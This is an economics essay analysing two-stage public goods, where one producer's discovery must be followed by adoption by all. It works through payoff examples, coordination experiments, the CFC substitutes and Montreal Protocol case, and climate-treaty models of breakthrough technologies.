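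Finally, the experimenters split some groups into pairs, with the original costs. Some students kept the same partner and others got a new one each round. Crawford observes that most people seem to consider the highest effort a good bet in a small group but not in a large one, which is consistent with the arithmetic. Choosing 7 instead of 1 pays if there is at least an even chance that everyone else will choose 7. A partner in a pair therefore needs to be only 50% reliable, while each of the others in a group of 14 to 16 needs to be about 95% reliable. Repeated play with one partner may also have helped, since it gave a player some reason to choose a high effort to influence the partner's next choice.

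The collapse can happen even if nobody is selfish or confused. Caparrós and Finus explain similar results in their own experiments by supposing that players sometimes make mistakes and know that others do too. Choosing 2 instead of 1 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that nobody else chooses 1. If each of seven other players has a 10% chance of choosing 1 by mistake, the chance that none does is 48%, so a careful player also chooses 1.

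Large groups can still succeed when the target is clear and the players can communicate. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 tokens. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €0.50 each, and each token returned €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15.

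Under the weakest-link rule, each member had to reach the threshold individually. In one version they all knew that it was 15 tokens. In another it was equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 20. In the matching versions where contributions were added together, the group's total had to reach 150, or a number from 100 to 200. The students first played a round without communicating and got no feedback. They then joined new groups, where each student announced a personal contribution and proposed a group total, neither of which was binding, before playing once more. The table shows the average chance of reaching the threshold.

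| Rule and threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, 15 each | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest-link, 10 to 20 each | 2% | 15% |
| Sum, 150 in total | 30% | 60% |
| Sum, 100 to 200 in total | 37% | 50% |

With a known threshold and pledges, groups of ten did better under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, perhaps partly because success was worth much more than it cost. Contributing 15 tokens cost a member a net €2.75 and could save €15. That is worth doing if there is at least an 18% chance that all nine others will do the same, so each of them needs to be only 83% reliable. Pledges suit this game because a member who means to contribute wants the others to know it. In the experiment, 99% of the students contributed at least 15 tokens, and nine of the ten groups succeeded.

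Groups succeeded much less often when the threshold was uncertain, although the average contribution did not fall. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because the most common contribution was still 15, and a group whose ten members all contribute 15 reaches a threshold between 10 and 20 only 55% of the time. A small minority of members caused most of the rest. With pledges, 5% of students contributed nothing, and 40% of the groups had a member who contributed fewer than 10 tokens, so those groups were certain to fail. Even when the threshold could only be 14, 15 or 16, the chance of success was 46%.

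The equilibria that Carlsson and colleagues had calculated beforehand suggested the opposite result. When the range of possible thresholds is wide, the only symmetric equilibrium under the sum is for nobody to contribute, while the weakest-link rule still has an equilibrium at every level from 10 to 20. In practice, groups under the sum did about as well as before, because generous members could make up for others. This half of the result is less secure, because earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg with the sum found that uncertainty cut success from 80% to 7%, and each version here had only eight to ten groups. But the fall from 90% to 15% under the weakest-link rule is large enough to take seriously. For a producer, the uncertainty could correspond to not knowing how thoroughly everyone must apply a method before it works.

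A promise that binds only if the others keep theirs is stronger than a pledge. In the team experiment that Caparrós and Finus report, players with the same payoffs as van Huyck's students could announce that they wanted to join a team. The team formed only if everyone who had announced this then confirmed. Each member proposed an effort, and the lowest proposal became the effort of the whole team. If everybody joined, proposing 7 carried no risk, because nobody could end up working harder than the rest. Players confirmed their teams about 90% of the time, and the lowest efforts were typically between 4 and 7, whereas without teams they had quickly fallen close to 1.

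## What happens when discovery must come before adoption?

A producer deciding whether to pay for research on a two-stage good has to think about what everyone will do with the result. The model used here to study that decision joins two standard parts, the best-shot and weakest-link rules from Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. It has three steps:

1. Each of the N producers decides whether to pay R for the discovery, without seeing what the others decide.
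2. If at least one pays, every producer gets the method for free. If nobody pays, the game ends and everyone gets 0.
3. Each producer decides whether to adopt the method, again without seeing the others' decisions. The payoffs are the same as before: b − c each if all adopt, and otherwise −c for an adopter and 0 for a refuser.

Suppose there are five producers, with b = 10, c = 3 and R = 5. If one pays for the discovery and all five adopt it, they gain 35 in total and the research costs 5, so the surplus is 30.

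### Solving adoption first

Once the producers have the method, the 5 that somebody spent on it is gone whatever they do, so it has no bearing on adoption. They face the assurance game again, in which "all adopt" and "none adopts" are both equilibria. Let m be the probability that willing producers coordinate on adopting. With probability 1 − m, none of them adopts, and nobody gains or loses. Before anyone knows how adoption will turn out, the discovery is therefore worth

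v = m(b − c)

to each producer. In the example that is 7 if adoption is certain and 3.5 if it is as likely as not.

Hirshleifer expected actors to settle on the best equilibrium, which would make m equal to 1. Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this, and they also give a theoretical reason to doubt it. They took a weaker-link good, which has only one equilibrium, and made it more and more like a weakest-link good, which has many. The equilibrium moved towards one of the many, but not the best one. For example, suppose each of five actors splits an income between private spending and the public good, and cares equally about both. In the best weakest-link equilibrium, each gives half of its income. In the one that Cornes and Hartley's method leads to, each gives a sixth, and this share shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Their actors choose how much to give, while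 adoption here is all or nothing, so we can't take a value for m from this result, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume m is 1.

### How much trust a discoverer needs

A producer that expects nobody else to pay for the discovery will pay for it only if

m(b − c) ≥ R

In the example, a producer will pay for the research alone only if 7m is at least 5, so m must be at least 0.71. The discovery is worth 35m to the five producers together, which covers its cost once m reaches 0.14. Between 0.14 and 0.71, the research is worth doing, but no producer will pay for it alone. If all five agree to pay 1 each, on condition that the others do too, m needs to be only 0.14 for each of them to take part. Doubt about adoption therefore deters a lone sponsor much sooner than it deters a group that shares the cost.

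The threshold of 0.71 is probably too low for a real sponsor. If the discoverer loses 3 instead of nothing when it adopts and the others don't follow, m must be at least 0.8. Research can also fail. If it has an 80% chance of success and failed adoption causes no loss, m must be at least 0.89. If the chance of success is below 71%, nobody will fund the research alone, even when adoption is certain.

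When m is high enough, the producers still have to settle who pays. If they all know which of them will do it, the discovery is certain and the good is supplied with probability m. If they have to guess, the mixed equilibrium from the earlier guessing game applies, with v = m(b − c). The chance that the good is supplied is then

m × [1 − (R/v)^(N/(N−1))]

| m | Value of discovery to each producer | Somebody pays | Good supplied | Good supplied if the payer is known |
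|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the producers have to guess, a fall in trust, m, from 1 to 0.9 cuts the chance of supply by about a third, from 0.34 to 0.23. Most of this drop comes from reduced research, because producers with less to gain from a discovery are less likely to pay for it. When the payer is known, the same fall in trust reduces provision by only a tenth, but provision falls to zero once m drops below 0.71.

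### One reluctant producer

Suppose that full adoption is worth only 2 to the fifth producer instead of 10. Adoption would still cost it 3, so it refuses, and one refusal is again enough to stop the other four. The discovery is then worthless, so nobody pays for it. Yet full adoption would have given the other four a combined net gain of 28 and the fifth a net loss of 1, leaving a surplus of 22 after the cost of research. Compensating the fifth would help research only if the sponsor expected the other four to pay the compensation.

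The possibility of a reluctant producer can have the same effect in a large group. Suppose each producer has a 5% chance of being unwilling, everyone learns who is unwilling after the discovery but before anyone adopts, and willing producers always coordinate. With five producers, there is an 81% chance that the other four are also willing, so the discovery is worth 5.7 to a willing discoverer, which will pay for it. With seven producers the discovery is worth 5.1, but with eight it is worth 4.9 and no producer will pay for it alone. Yet the expected surplus rises from 22 with five producers to 32 with eight. An industry can therefore lose its research as it grows, even though the research has become more valuable to the industry as a whole.

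### Does doubt about adoption really discourage research?

The model predicts that sponsors will stop paying for research if they doubt that anyone will use the result. The search for substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, foams and solvents, offers a good comparison. In the 1970s, scientists warned that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) recounts that some manufacturers began research on substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981. They estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they saw little sign of regulation that would make anybody switch.

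In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which set a schedule for cutting CFCs and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. Dugoua counted the US patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes and compared them with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before the agreement, the average substitute appeared in about five patents a year. From 1988 to 1992 the agreement added about 21 a year to that, an increase of almost 400%. When she treated the 14 substitutes as one group and compared it with a weighted mix of other chemicals, the increase was about 135%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it is large by either method.

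Dugoua found that patents for substitutes rose gradually after the agreement. If firms had already had the substitutes and kept them secret until then, as some people have argued, we would expect a burst of patents straight afterwards. Two large producers, DuPont and Allied, did file some influential patents within weeks, so they may have had a head start. Consumer pressure doesn't seem to explain the increase either, since patents also rose sharply for substitutes with purely industrial uses.

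This is good evidence that expected use encourages research, but weaker evidence for the rest of the model. The manufacturers hoped to sell their substitutes, and patents helped them do so, whereas a discoverer in the model gives the method away. A country that cut its CFCs also did some good even if other countries didn't cut theirs. The manufacturers' problem in 1981 was that few customers had a reason to switch, not that willing adopters failed to coordinate.

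Vaccines provide a second comparison. Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three US policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable to develop. A 1986 policy protected manufacturers from lawsuits over childhood vaccines, a 1991 policy recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and a 1993 policy made flu vaccination free for people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The number of new clinical trials for vaccines against these six diseases rose 2.5-fold relative to vaccines against other diseases.

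But Finkelstein found no increase in new animal trials or patent applications. Her data on these earlier stages were poorer, so she could have missed an effect. All six diseases also already had vaccines, so firms were mostly working on improvements. Even so, it seems plausible that the prospect of wide use does more to encourage work on products that are nearly ready than on basic discoveries, whose sponsors have to predict adoption many years ahead.

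### When little research is an adoption problem

In the model, paying for a line of research that producers neglect can be exactly the right remedy or completely useless, depending on why they neglect it.

Suppose that m is 0.9 and the producers have to guess who will pay, so the chance of supply is 0.23. If an outsider pays for the discovery, the chance rises to 0.9, whereas removing all doubt about adoption raises it only to 0.34, so the main problem is free-riding on the discovery. Now suppose that m is 0.5. Nobody pays for the discovery, because it is worth only 3.5. With a grant of slightly more than 1.5, a lone producer would pay the rest, and the good would have an even chance of being supplied. If m were raised to 0.75 instead, the same producer would pay without a grant, and the chance of supply would be higher.

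With the reluctant fifth producer, however, an outsider could pay the whole 5 and get a method that nobody uses. From outside, this case looks the same as the one where m is 0.5, since nobody is doing research in either. Before funding neglected research, a sponsor should therefore ask whether each producer would use the method if it already had it for free.

### A better method or a cheaper one

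A discoverer can often choose which method to look for. Suppose the reluctant producer's rivals could instead pay 5 to discover a weaker method, which gives everyone a fifth less benefit but costs only 1.5 to adopt. The four keen producers would each get 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. The reluctant producer would get 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, just enough to make it willing to adopt. The discovery is now worth paying for if m is at least 0.77, and the surplus is 21.1. The stronger method would produce a slightly larger surplus of 22 if everyone adopted it, but not everyone would.

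A milder version of this choice arises even when every producer is normally willing. Suppose the original method has b = 10 and c = 3, and a slightly better but more expensive one has b = 12 and c = 4.5. If everyone adopts, the more expensive method leaves each producer with 7.5 instead of 7. A discoverer should still prefer the cheaper method if choosing the more expensive one would reduce the chance of full adoption by more than about 7%.

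A method with a larger benefit can be worth less to its discoverer if it is more expensive to adopt. Suppose each producer has a 5% chance of having unusual equipment that triples the cost of adopting any method. Such a producer would be willing to pay 9 to adopt the original method for a benefit of 10, but would refuse to pay 13.5 to adopt the more expensive one for a benefit of 12. If willing producers always coordinate, the original method is worth 7 to a discoverer with ordinary equipment, while the more expensive one is worth only 6.1 because another producer might refuse it. Under the weakest-link rule, the discoverer should consider the highest adoption cost in the group, and its own cost may be a poor guide to that.

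The ozone case fits this prediction but is a weak test of it. Dugoua found strong growth in patents for three substitutes that could replace the main CFCs with little change to equipment. Patents for one of them, HFC-134a, rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year by the end of the decade. But these three were also the most promising technically, so firms didn't have to give up quality to get easy adoption.

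### The order of moves

So far the producers have chosen without seeing what the others do. Suppose instead that they decide about the discovery in a fixed order and everyone sees each decision. The first four can decline, because they know the fifth will have nobody left to rely on. The fifth then pays if 7m is at least 5.

If the producers adopt one at a time, publicly and irreversibly, reasoning back from the last producer leads all of them to adopt, so in theory m rises to 1. The table shows the chance that the good is supplied for each combination, when m would otherwise be 0.9 or 0.6.

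| Discovery decisions | Adoption decisions | Supply if m would be 0.9 | Supply if m would be 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Simultaneous | 0.23 | 0 |
| In turn | Simultaneous | 0.90 | 0 |
| Simultaneous | In turn | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| In turn | In turn | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Settling who will pay for the discovery helps most when trust is high. When trust is low, it does nothing by itself, because even the last producer would rather go without the method than pay 5 for something worth 4.2. The producers first have to make adoption more reliable.

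The figures that assume producers decide in turn whether to pursue the discovery are optimistic, because research rarely has a last mover. A producer that declines this year can start next year, so the decision becomes a waiting game.

People may also resent being left to pay. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment in which two people's contributions were added together. Contributing in turn lowered the total, as Varian had predicted. But some late contributors punished partners who had given little by giving less than was in their own interest, so early contributors gave more than theory predicted. In the two-stage example, when m is 1, the last producer gains 2 by paying while the others gain 7 each, so it might refuse out of spite. However, second players in Prasnikar and Roth's best-shot game often paid even when the result was more lopsided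 than this, so refusal is probably not the usual response.

The discoverer can also help by adopting first. Once it has done so publicly, each of the remaining four depends on only three others, and the reliability it needs from each of them falls from 74% to 67%. Even paying for the research may reassure the others a little, because a producer that spends 5 on a discovery presumably expects full adoption and intends to take part. However, the others learn nothing from that payment about anyone else's plans.

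### If partial adoption is worth something

The results change if adoption follows a weaker-link rule. Suppose everyone gets nine-tenths of the full benefit if four of the five producers adopt, four-tenths if three adopt, and nothing if fewer do. The reluctant fifth producer still refuses, but the project can now succeed without it. Each of the other four gets 9 − 3 = 6 if they all adopt, but only 4 if it alone drops out. A lone producer will pay for the discovery if m, now the chance that these four coordinate, is at least 0.83. The surplus is 20.8, compared with zero under the pure rule.

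If all five producers value the method at 10, though, the softer rule lowers the surplus slightly, from 30 to 28. The fifth adopter would add only 1 to its own benefit at a cost of 3, so one producer refuses and gets 9 while the others get 6. The producers now have a reason to compete to be the one that refuses. A producer sure of being that one would value the discovery more than anyone else, so it might even pay for a method it didn't intend to use.

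### If the discoverer benefits from its own use

A method may also be useful to a producer that adopts it alone. Suppose that the discoverer gets a of its benefit of 10 just by using the method itself, and the rest only if everyone adopts. If a is at least 3, the discoverer will use the method whatever the others do, and the discovery is worth

m(b − c) + (1 − m)(a − c)

With a = 4, the discoverer invests in discovery if m is at least 0.67, only a little below the original 0.71. With a = 6 the threshold falls to 0.5, and with a = 8 the discoverer invests even if it is sure that nobody will follow. A private benefit must be quite large to make up for serious doubt about adoption.

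The private benefit does more good if every producer gets it. When a is above 3 for all of them, each adopts regardless of what the others do, and m is 1. A smaller private benefit still reduces the trust that adoption requires. With a = 2, a producer should adopt if there is at least a 12.5% chance that all the others will, compared with 30% when using the method alone is worth nothing.

### If producers commit before the research

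Producers could also sign a binding contract in advance, each agreeing to adopt whatever the research finds on condition that all the others sign. No producer would then risk adopting alone, so m would become 1 and the discovery would be worth 7 to each of them. The same contract could settle who pays for the research by splitting the cost, leaving each producer with a net gain of 6.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) analyses a general version of this idea, in which players commit themselves to rules for responding to each other's choices. Many such rules can overcome mistrust in a weakest-link game. The most notable is to match the lowest contribution among the other players, which in the two-stage model means adopting if all the others adopt. If every producer commits to this rule, it is consistent with either all of them adopting or none, so the contract should specify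 that everyone adopts whenever the rules allow it.

The timing of a commitment matters too. *Timing and Commitment of Environmental Policy, Adoption of New Technology* (Requate, 2005) compares environmental policies that a government fixes before research, after a discovery but before adoption, or after adoption. In the two-stage model, a contract signed after the discovery secures adoption as well as an earlier one, but it encourages research only if the sponsor foresaw the contract.

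The reluctant fifth producer loses 1 if everyone adopts, so it has no reason to sign a conditional contract, but a legal rule might lead it to adopt. Varian shows that in a weakest-link system, a court can get the best result by setting a standard of care and making anyone who falls below it pay for the resulting losses. If the standard requires using the method and the other four producers have adopted it, the fifth producer's refusal deprives the others of 40 in benefits. The fifth producer would rather lose 1 by adopting than pay 40 in damages. This requires a court with authority over every producer and a standard whose benefits justify its cost.

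Producers that commit early also do so before anyone knows what adoption will cost. Suppose the cost has a 90% chance of being 2 and a 10% chance of being 12, which averages 3. A producer that has promised to adopt whatever the cost expects to gain 7. If the contract lets everyone out when the cost exceeds 10, the producer expects to gain 7.2. But if producers can't check each other's costs, the same clause lets one of them exaggerate its costs and leave.

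If the discoverer sells the method instead of giving it away, the contract should also set the price. Otherwise the discoverer can overcharge producers who have promised to adopt. If producers have made no promise, the discoverer risks being underpaid. Finkelstein mentions the temptation to press developers for a low price once a technology exists, because by then they have already spent the money. A developer that expects this may not start.

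The Montreal Protocol dealt with unknown costs by starting small. The 1987 targets required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, which was about what the industry thought feasible. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete ban. Dugoua argues that the modest but binding first step led firms to do research, which lowered the expected cost of going further and made stricter targets easier to agree on. Producers who won't promise to fully adopt an unknown method might still make a limited promise like this. For a pure weakest-link good, however, the limited step would have to be useful in itself, or cheap enough that producers would take it to encourage research.

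## What do published models of research followed by adoption find?

No published model seems to combine best-shot discovery with weakest-link adoption. The closest work on health models one step at a time. In Barrett's model of eradication, countries already have a vaccine and decide whether to use it. Arce and Sandler studied weaker-link contributions without a prior research step, and Caparrós and Finus studied the containment of COVID-19 before there was a vaccine. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (2020) examines how countries reach agreements on a weakest-link good, also without a discovery step.

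Some published games have two linked stages, but contributions add up in both. In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024), players decide separately whether to pay into each stage. The first pot grows by a factor r₁ and joins the second-stage payments, and the total then grows by a factor r₂ before the players share it. *Tactical cooperation of defectors in a multi-stage public goods game* (2021) reports that if r₁ × r₂ is high enough, players who put nothing into the second stage still gain by paying into the first. With five players, equal shares and both factors at 2.5, a unit paid into the first stage returns 1.25 to the payer, while a unit paid into the second returns only 0.50. A player may therefore fund the first stage while planning to free-ride on the second.

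Brown and Susskind (2020) applied both rules in a verbal account of the pandemic, *International cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, published in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*. They called vaccine discovery a best-shot good and stopping the spread of the virus a weakest-link good. They saw that most attempts at a vaccine would fail and that one success would be enough, but only if its owner shared it and somebody then mass-produced it and distributed it to every country. They did not attach payoffs to these steps, so we can't use their account to work out how doubt about distribution would affect spending on research.

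### Treaties on breakthrough technologies

The closest formal work is about climate change. In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Barrett asked whether countries would cooperate better on developing and adopting a new technology than on cutting emissions. He concluded that in general they would not, unless the technology becomes more attractive as more countries adopt it.

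The general case is easiest to follow in the simplified version in *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2010). Each country that adopts the technology gives a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. Suppose there are ten countries, the research is finished, and adoption costs each country 3.5. No country adopts alone, because it would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 1. If all ten adopted, each would receive a benefit of 10, for a net gain of 6.5.

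A treaty would attract only four of the ten countries. Each member would get 4 at a cost of 3.5, a net gain of 0.5. If one left, the other three would get only 3 each at the same cost, so they would give up the technology and the leaver would get nothing. A fifth country has no reason to join, because it would gain 1.5 as a member and already gets 4 for free as an outsider. Economists call such a coalition stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The ten countries gain 26 in total, compared with 65 if all of them adopted. The arithmetic is the same for cutting emissions, which is why Barrett expected so little from making treaties about technology instead.

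The exception is a technology with increasing returns. In a pipeline network for captured carbon dioxide, for example, each user's costs probably fall as more users join. *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies* (Narita and Wagner, 2011) sets out Barrett's formula for this case. In a numerical example, each adopter gives every country a benefit of 4. Adoption costs a country 10 if it adopts alone, and 1 less for each other country that adopts. A country that doesn't adopt makes ordinary emission cuts, which cost it 1 and give every country a benefit of 2.

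Counting only the effect of its own choice, a country has a net gain of 1 from ordinary cuts. Adoption gives the same net gain once seven of the other nine countries have adopted, and a larger one once eight have. If all ten adopt, each ends up with 39, compared with 19 if they all make ordinary cuts. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the treaty has to get countries to the better one, and no member then gains by leaving. Barrett argued that an expensive technology can therefore be a better basis for a treaty than cheaper cuts.

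Weakest-link adoption is an extreme form of increasing returns, so a two-stage good falls under Barrett's exception to his general pessimism. However, a country needs all nine of the others to adopt instead of seven, so a single refusal is enough to make adoption fail.

Increasing returns may not be the only exception. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* considers a technology that captures carbon dioxide from the air at a high but constant cost per extra unit. When countries prefer a treaty that cuts emissions as cheaply as possible, this option substantially increases cooperation on ordinary emissions cuts.

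### Research that makes adoption cheaper

In Barrett's model, a fixed amount of research buys a technology with a fixed adoption cost. Hoel and de Zeeuw let further research make adoption cheaper. Without a treaty, their game has two stages:

1. Each of N countries decides how much to spend on research. The total, M, determines the adoption cost c(M), which is the same for every country.
2. Each country decides whether to adopt.

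Each extra unit of research lowers the adoption cost by less than the unit before. While that cost is above 1, a unit of research saves any single country less than one unit, so no country would develop the technology just for itself.

A country gets 1 from its own adoption, whatever the others do. It is therefore willing to adopt once research has brought the cost down to 1. If M₁ is the research needed for that and the countries share it equally, each ends up with

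N − 1 − M₁/N

This is zero or more as long as M₁ is at most N(N − 1). If M₁ is higher, no equilibrium of this kind exists.

With ten countries and an M₁ of 40, the limit is 90, so the condition holds. Each country pays 4 for research and 1 for adoption, gets 10, and nets 5. Each country's research payment is pivotal. If one country withholds its 4, total research spending falls to 36, the adoption cost stays slightly above 1, and nobody adopts. That country saves 4 but nets 0 instead of 5.

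There is also still an equilibrium in which nobody does research. A country that pays its 4 loses it if any other country fails to pay, and gains 5 if they all pay. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if the country thinks each of the other nine is at least about 91% likely to pay. So the countries have to trust each other to fund the research, even though adoption takes no trust here.

### Why a large coalition can hold

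Ten countries acting separately also spend more than they should. Suppose each country's adoption cost is c(M) = 50/(M + 10), where M is total research spending. The cost is then 5 without research and 1 after 40 units of it. The cheapest plan for all ten together is to spend about 12 on research and accept an adoption cost of 2.2 each, which leaves each country with a net benefit of 6.5. Separate countries can't follow this plan, because none of them would pay 2.2 for its own benefit of 1. They need 40 units of research before they will adopt, and each nets 5.

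A coalition can do better if its members agree to adopt for each other's sake. In Barrett's model, countries fund the research before they know who will be in the treaty, whereas in Hoel and de Zeeuw's they decide whether to join before the research starts. The potential members then either choose a level of research together and adopt, or go back to the equilibrium that nets each country 5. The table shows what coalitions of different sizes would achieve under the cost formula above.

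| Members | Research | Adoption cost | Each member nets | Each outsider nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 8 |
| 9 | 11.2 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 9 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 6.5 | – |

Eight countries would net 4.3 each by acting together, so they would rather go back to netting 5 each. Nine countries would act together and net 5.4 each. None of the nine would leave, because the other eight would then disband and the leaver would get only 5. A tenth country wouldn't join, because it gets 9 as an outsider and would get only 6.5 as a member. The largest stable coalition therefore has nine members, compared with four in the example with a fixed cost.

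This result depends on what countries expect after a breakdown. Hoel and de Zeeuw assume that they would fall back on the equilibrium in which everyone pays for research. If they instead expected nobody to do any research, the coalition would be less stable, even though a leaver would have much less to fall back on. Eight countries would carry on without the leaver, since 4.3 each is better than nothing, and the leaver would get 8 without paying. The coalition would shrink to five members, with a gain of 0.7 each, at which point one more departure would make it collapse. The same thing happens if M₁ is above N(N − 1), because the equilibrium in which everyone pays then doesn't exist.

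Research can also be productive enough for a coalition to lower the adoption cost below 1. Outsiders then adopt too, but only the members pay for the research. Hoel and de Zeeuw show that a coalition much larger than the minimum size is then unlikely to last. Ten members would stay together only if one departure cut research by at least 90%, which they consider implausible.

Membership must also be binding until adoption is complete, because once the research is finished, a member facing an adoption cost of 2.2 would do better to leave and benefit from the others' adoption. This is another reason for producers to commit before the research starts.

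### If one refusal is enough to ruin adoption

Hoel and de Zeeuw's model differs from a two-stage good in both steps. Research spending adds up, so each country's contribution slightly lowers the cost of adopting the technology. This fits climate change, which Barrett argued in *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution* (2009) could not be solved by a single technology deployed by a single government. Even wind power needs better transmission and storage before it can supply much more electricity. Adoption also adds up, since each adopter benefits everyone and nine adopters are almost as good as ten.

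Suppose we keep their research stage but make adoption weakest-link, so that each country gets N if all adopt and nothing otherwise. A country that expects the others to adopt would now lose N by refusing, rather than the 1 it would lose in the original model, so it will adopt at any cost up to N. With ten countries, full adoption can be an equilibrium at a cost of up to 10. In the example, adoption costs only 5 before any research, so all ten could adopt immediately and net 5 each.

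It is also still an equilibrium for no country to adopt, so the countries now need research to lower the cost and risk of adopting. When each adopter benefited everyone, they needed it to make adoption worth its cost to each of them. At a cost of 5, a country must think each of the other nine is about 93% reliable before it will adopt. After 40 units of research, the cost is 1 and the required reliability falls to 77%.

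If every country is sure to adopt, free-riding moves from adoption to research. The first unit of research saves the ten countries about 5 in total, but each saves only about 0.5, which is too little for any of them to pay for the unit alone. A coalition could pay, but a country that stayed out would still adopt and benefit from the lower cost without helping to fund the research. By the same test of stability, only three countries would form a research coalition. They would spend 2.2 in total and net 5.17 each, while the other seven would net 5.92 each.

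The ten countries could do better by agreeing to adopt only a method that met a set standard. Suppose they all expect adoption to go ahead only if research reaches 12.4. If each contributes its share of 1.24, each nets 6.5, and adoption fails if any one of them contributes less. This is an equilibrium, but the threat to reject a method that falls short is weak. If research reached only 12, all ten would still gain by adopting, and they would presumably be tempted to drop the standard.

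### When expectations decide

The two-stage model represents expectations about adoption with a single probability, m. *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017) examines where such expectations come from when adoption takes time. It starts from Barrett's technology with increasing returns and divides the countries into frontrunners, which can adopt immediately, and followers, which can adopt only later. No country can reverse its adoption.

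In the earlier example of increasing returns, suppose six of the ten countries are frontrunners. If only those six adopt, each is 2 a year worse off than if it had made ordinary cuts. If the four followers also adopt, each frontrunner is 2 a year better off. Suppose the followers decide after one year and the technology lasts for another three. A frontrunner that expects the other five to adopt would gain 4 in total by adopting if the followers join and lose 8 if they don't, so it needs to be at least two-thirds confident that they will.

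The followers need confidence too, because each of them gains only if at least two of the other three adopt. The frontrunners will hold back if they don't expect the followers to adopt, and then the followers have no reason to adopt.

Narita and Wagner then let countries adopt or abandon the technology at any time, but made switching more expensive when many countries switch at once. Two patterns are possible. In one, the share of countries already using the technology settles the matter. Adoption spreads to everyone if that share is above a tipping point, which is 70% in the example, and dies out if it is below. In the other, there is a range of starting shares from which adoption can go either way, depending on what countries expect. This second pattern occurs when

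δ² < 4s/F

Here δ is the discount rate, s is how much a country saves each year when all other countries use the technology rather than none, and F is what switching would cost each country if all of them switched within one year. Expectations therefore matter most when countries are patient, switching is cheap and the savings from wide use are large. At a discount rate of 5%, the condition holds unless F is more than 1,600 times s. In this model, expectations should matter for almost any technology with increasing returns.

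They suggest two remedies. One is to set a long-term target, even a non-binding one, that leads countries to expect full adoption. They interpret the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 2°C as such a target, although their support for the idea is theoretical. The other is to choose a technology that is expensive to switch into or out of, because it locks in the frontrunners and so reassures the followers.

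The second remedy looks risky for a new discovery. Nobody uses a new method at first, so its starting share is zero, which is below any tipping point. If switching costs were high enough for the starting share to determine whether a method spreads, the new method would never spread without outside help. Lock-in helps only after the frontrunners have adopted the method.

### If somebody owns the method

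In Barrett's model and in Hoel and de Zeeuw's, the results of research are free to every country. A patent would let the discoverer charge for them, and the effect would depend on how adoption works. When each adopter benefits everyone, countries acting separately do just enough research to lower the adoption cost to 1, which is what a country gains from its own adoption. Any added fee would stop every country from adopting. In the example, research would have to rise from 40 to 90 to leave room for a fee of 0.5.

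A discoverer could charge other countries much more under weakest-link adoption. When adoption costs 1, each country gains 9 if all adopt, so the discoverer could charge the other nine countries up to 81 in total. That is about twice the 40 it spent on research, so with a patent, one country could be willing to pay for the whole discovery.

But a fee also makes adoption riskier. If each adopter has to pay 5 upfront, it stands to lose 6 instead of 1 when another country refuses, so each of the others must be at least 94% likely to adopt, up from 77%, for adoption to be worthwhile. The discoverer can avoid this by collecting the fee only after everyone has adopted, but it would have to fix the price in advance, as with an early contract.

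Brown and Susskind warned that once somebody had supplied a best-shot good, countries might try to exclude those who had not contributed to it. With a pure two-stage good, a discoverer that benefits only from full adoption would harm itself by excluding a producer, because that producer couldn't adopt. Instead, any producer can refuse to pay and still threaten not to adopt, which would leave the discoverer with nothing.

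## When will rich actors pay for others to adopt?

A producer that would lose by adopting may adopt if somebody covers the loss. In the earlier five-producer example, the fifth producer refused because adoption cost it 3 and full adoption was worth only 2 to it, a loss of 1. If another producer promises to pay it slightly more than 1 for adopting, it comes out ahead. A single keen producer could afford both this payment and the research. It would get 10 and spend 3 on adoption, 5 on research and just over 1 on the payment, which leaves it almost 1 ahead.

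The payment has to depend on adoption, because if the fifth producer got the money in advance with no conditions, it would do best to keep the money and refuse to adopt.

The two sides also have to decide who bears the risk that somebody else refuses. Suppose the fifth producer is 90% sure that the other four will adopt. It will accept either 1.20 for its own adoption, whatever the others do, or 1.33 payable only if everybody adopts. Both offers cost the payer 1.20 on average. But if any of the other four refuses, the fifth producer loses 1.80 under the first offer and the full 3 under the second.

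Now suppose full adoption is worth nothing to the fifth producer, so the payment has to be 3. The research and the payment together cost 8. A producer that covers both by itself loses 1, but two producers that split the cost equally each gain 3.

### Free-riding among the payers

Adoption still follows the weakest-link rule, but paying the weakest link to adopt is a best-shot good, because one actor can do it for everyone. Once the research is finished, each of the four keen producers would gain 7 from full adoption, so any of them would pay 3 to secure it if nobody else did. Each would prefer that another producer paid.

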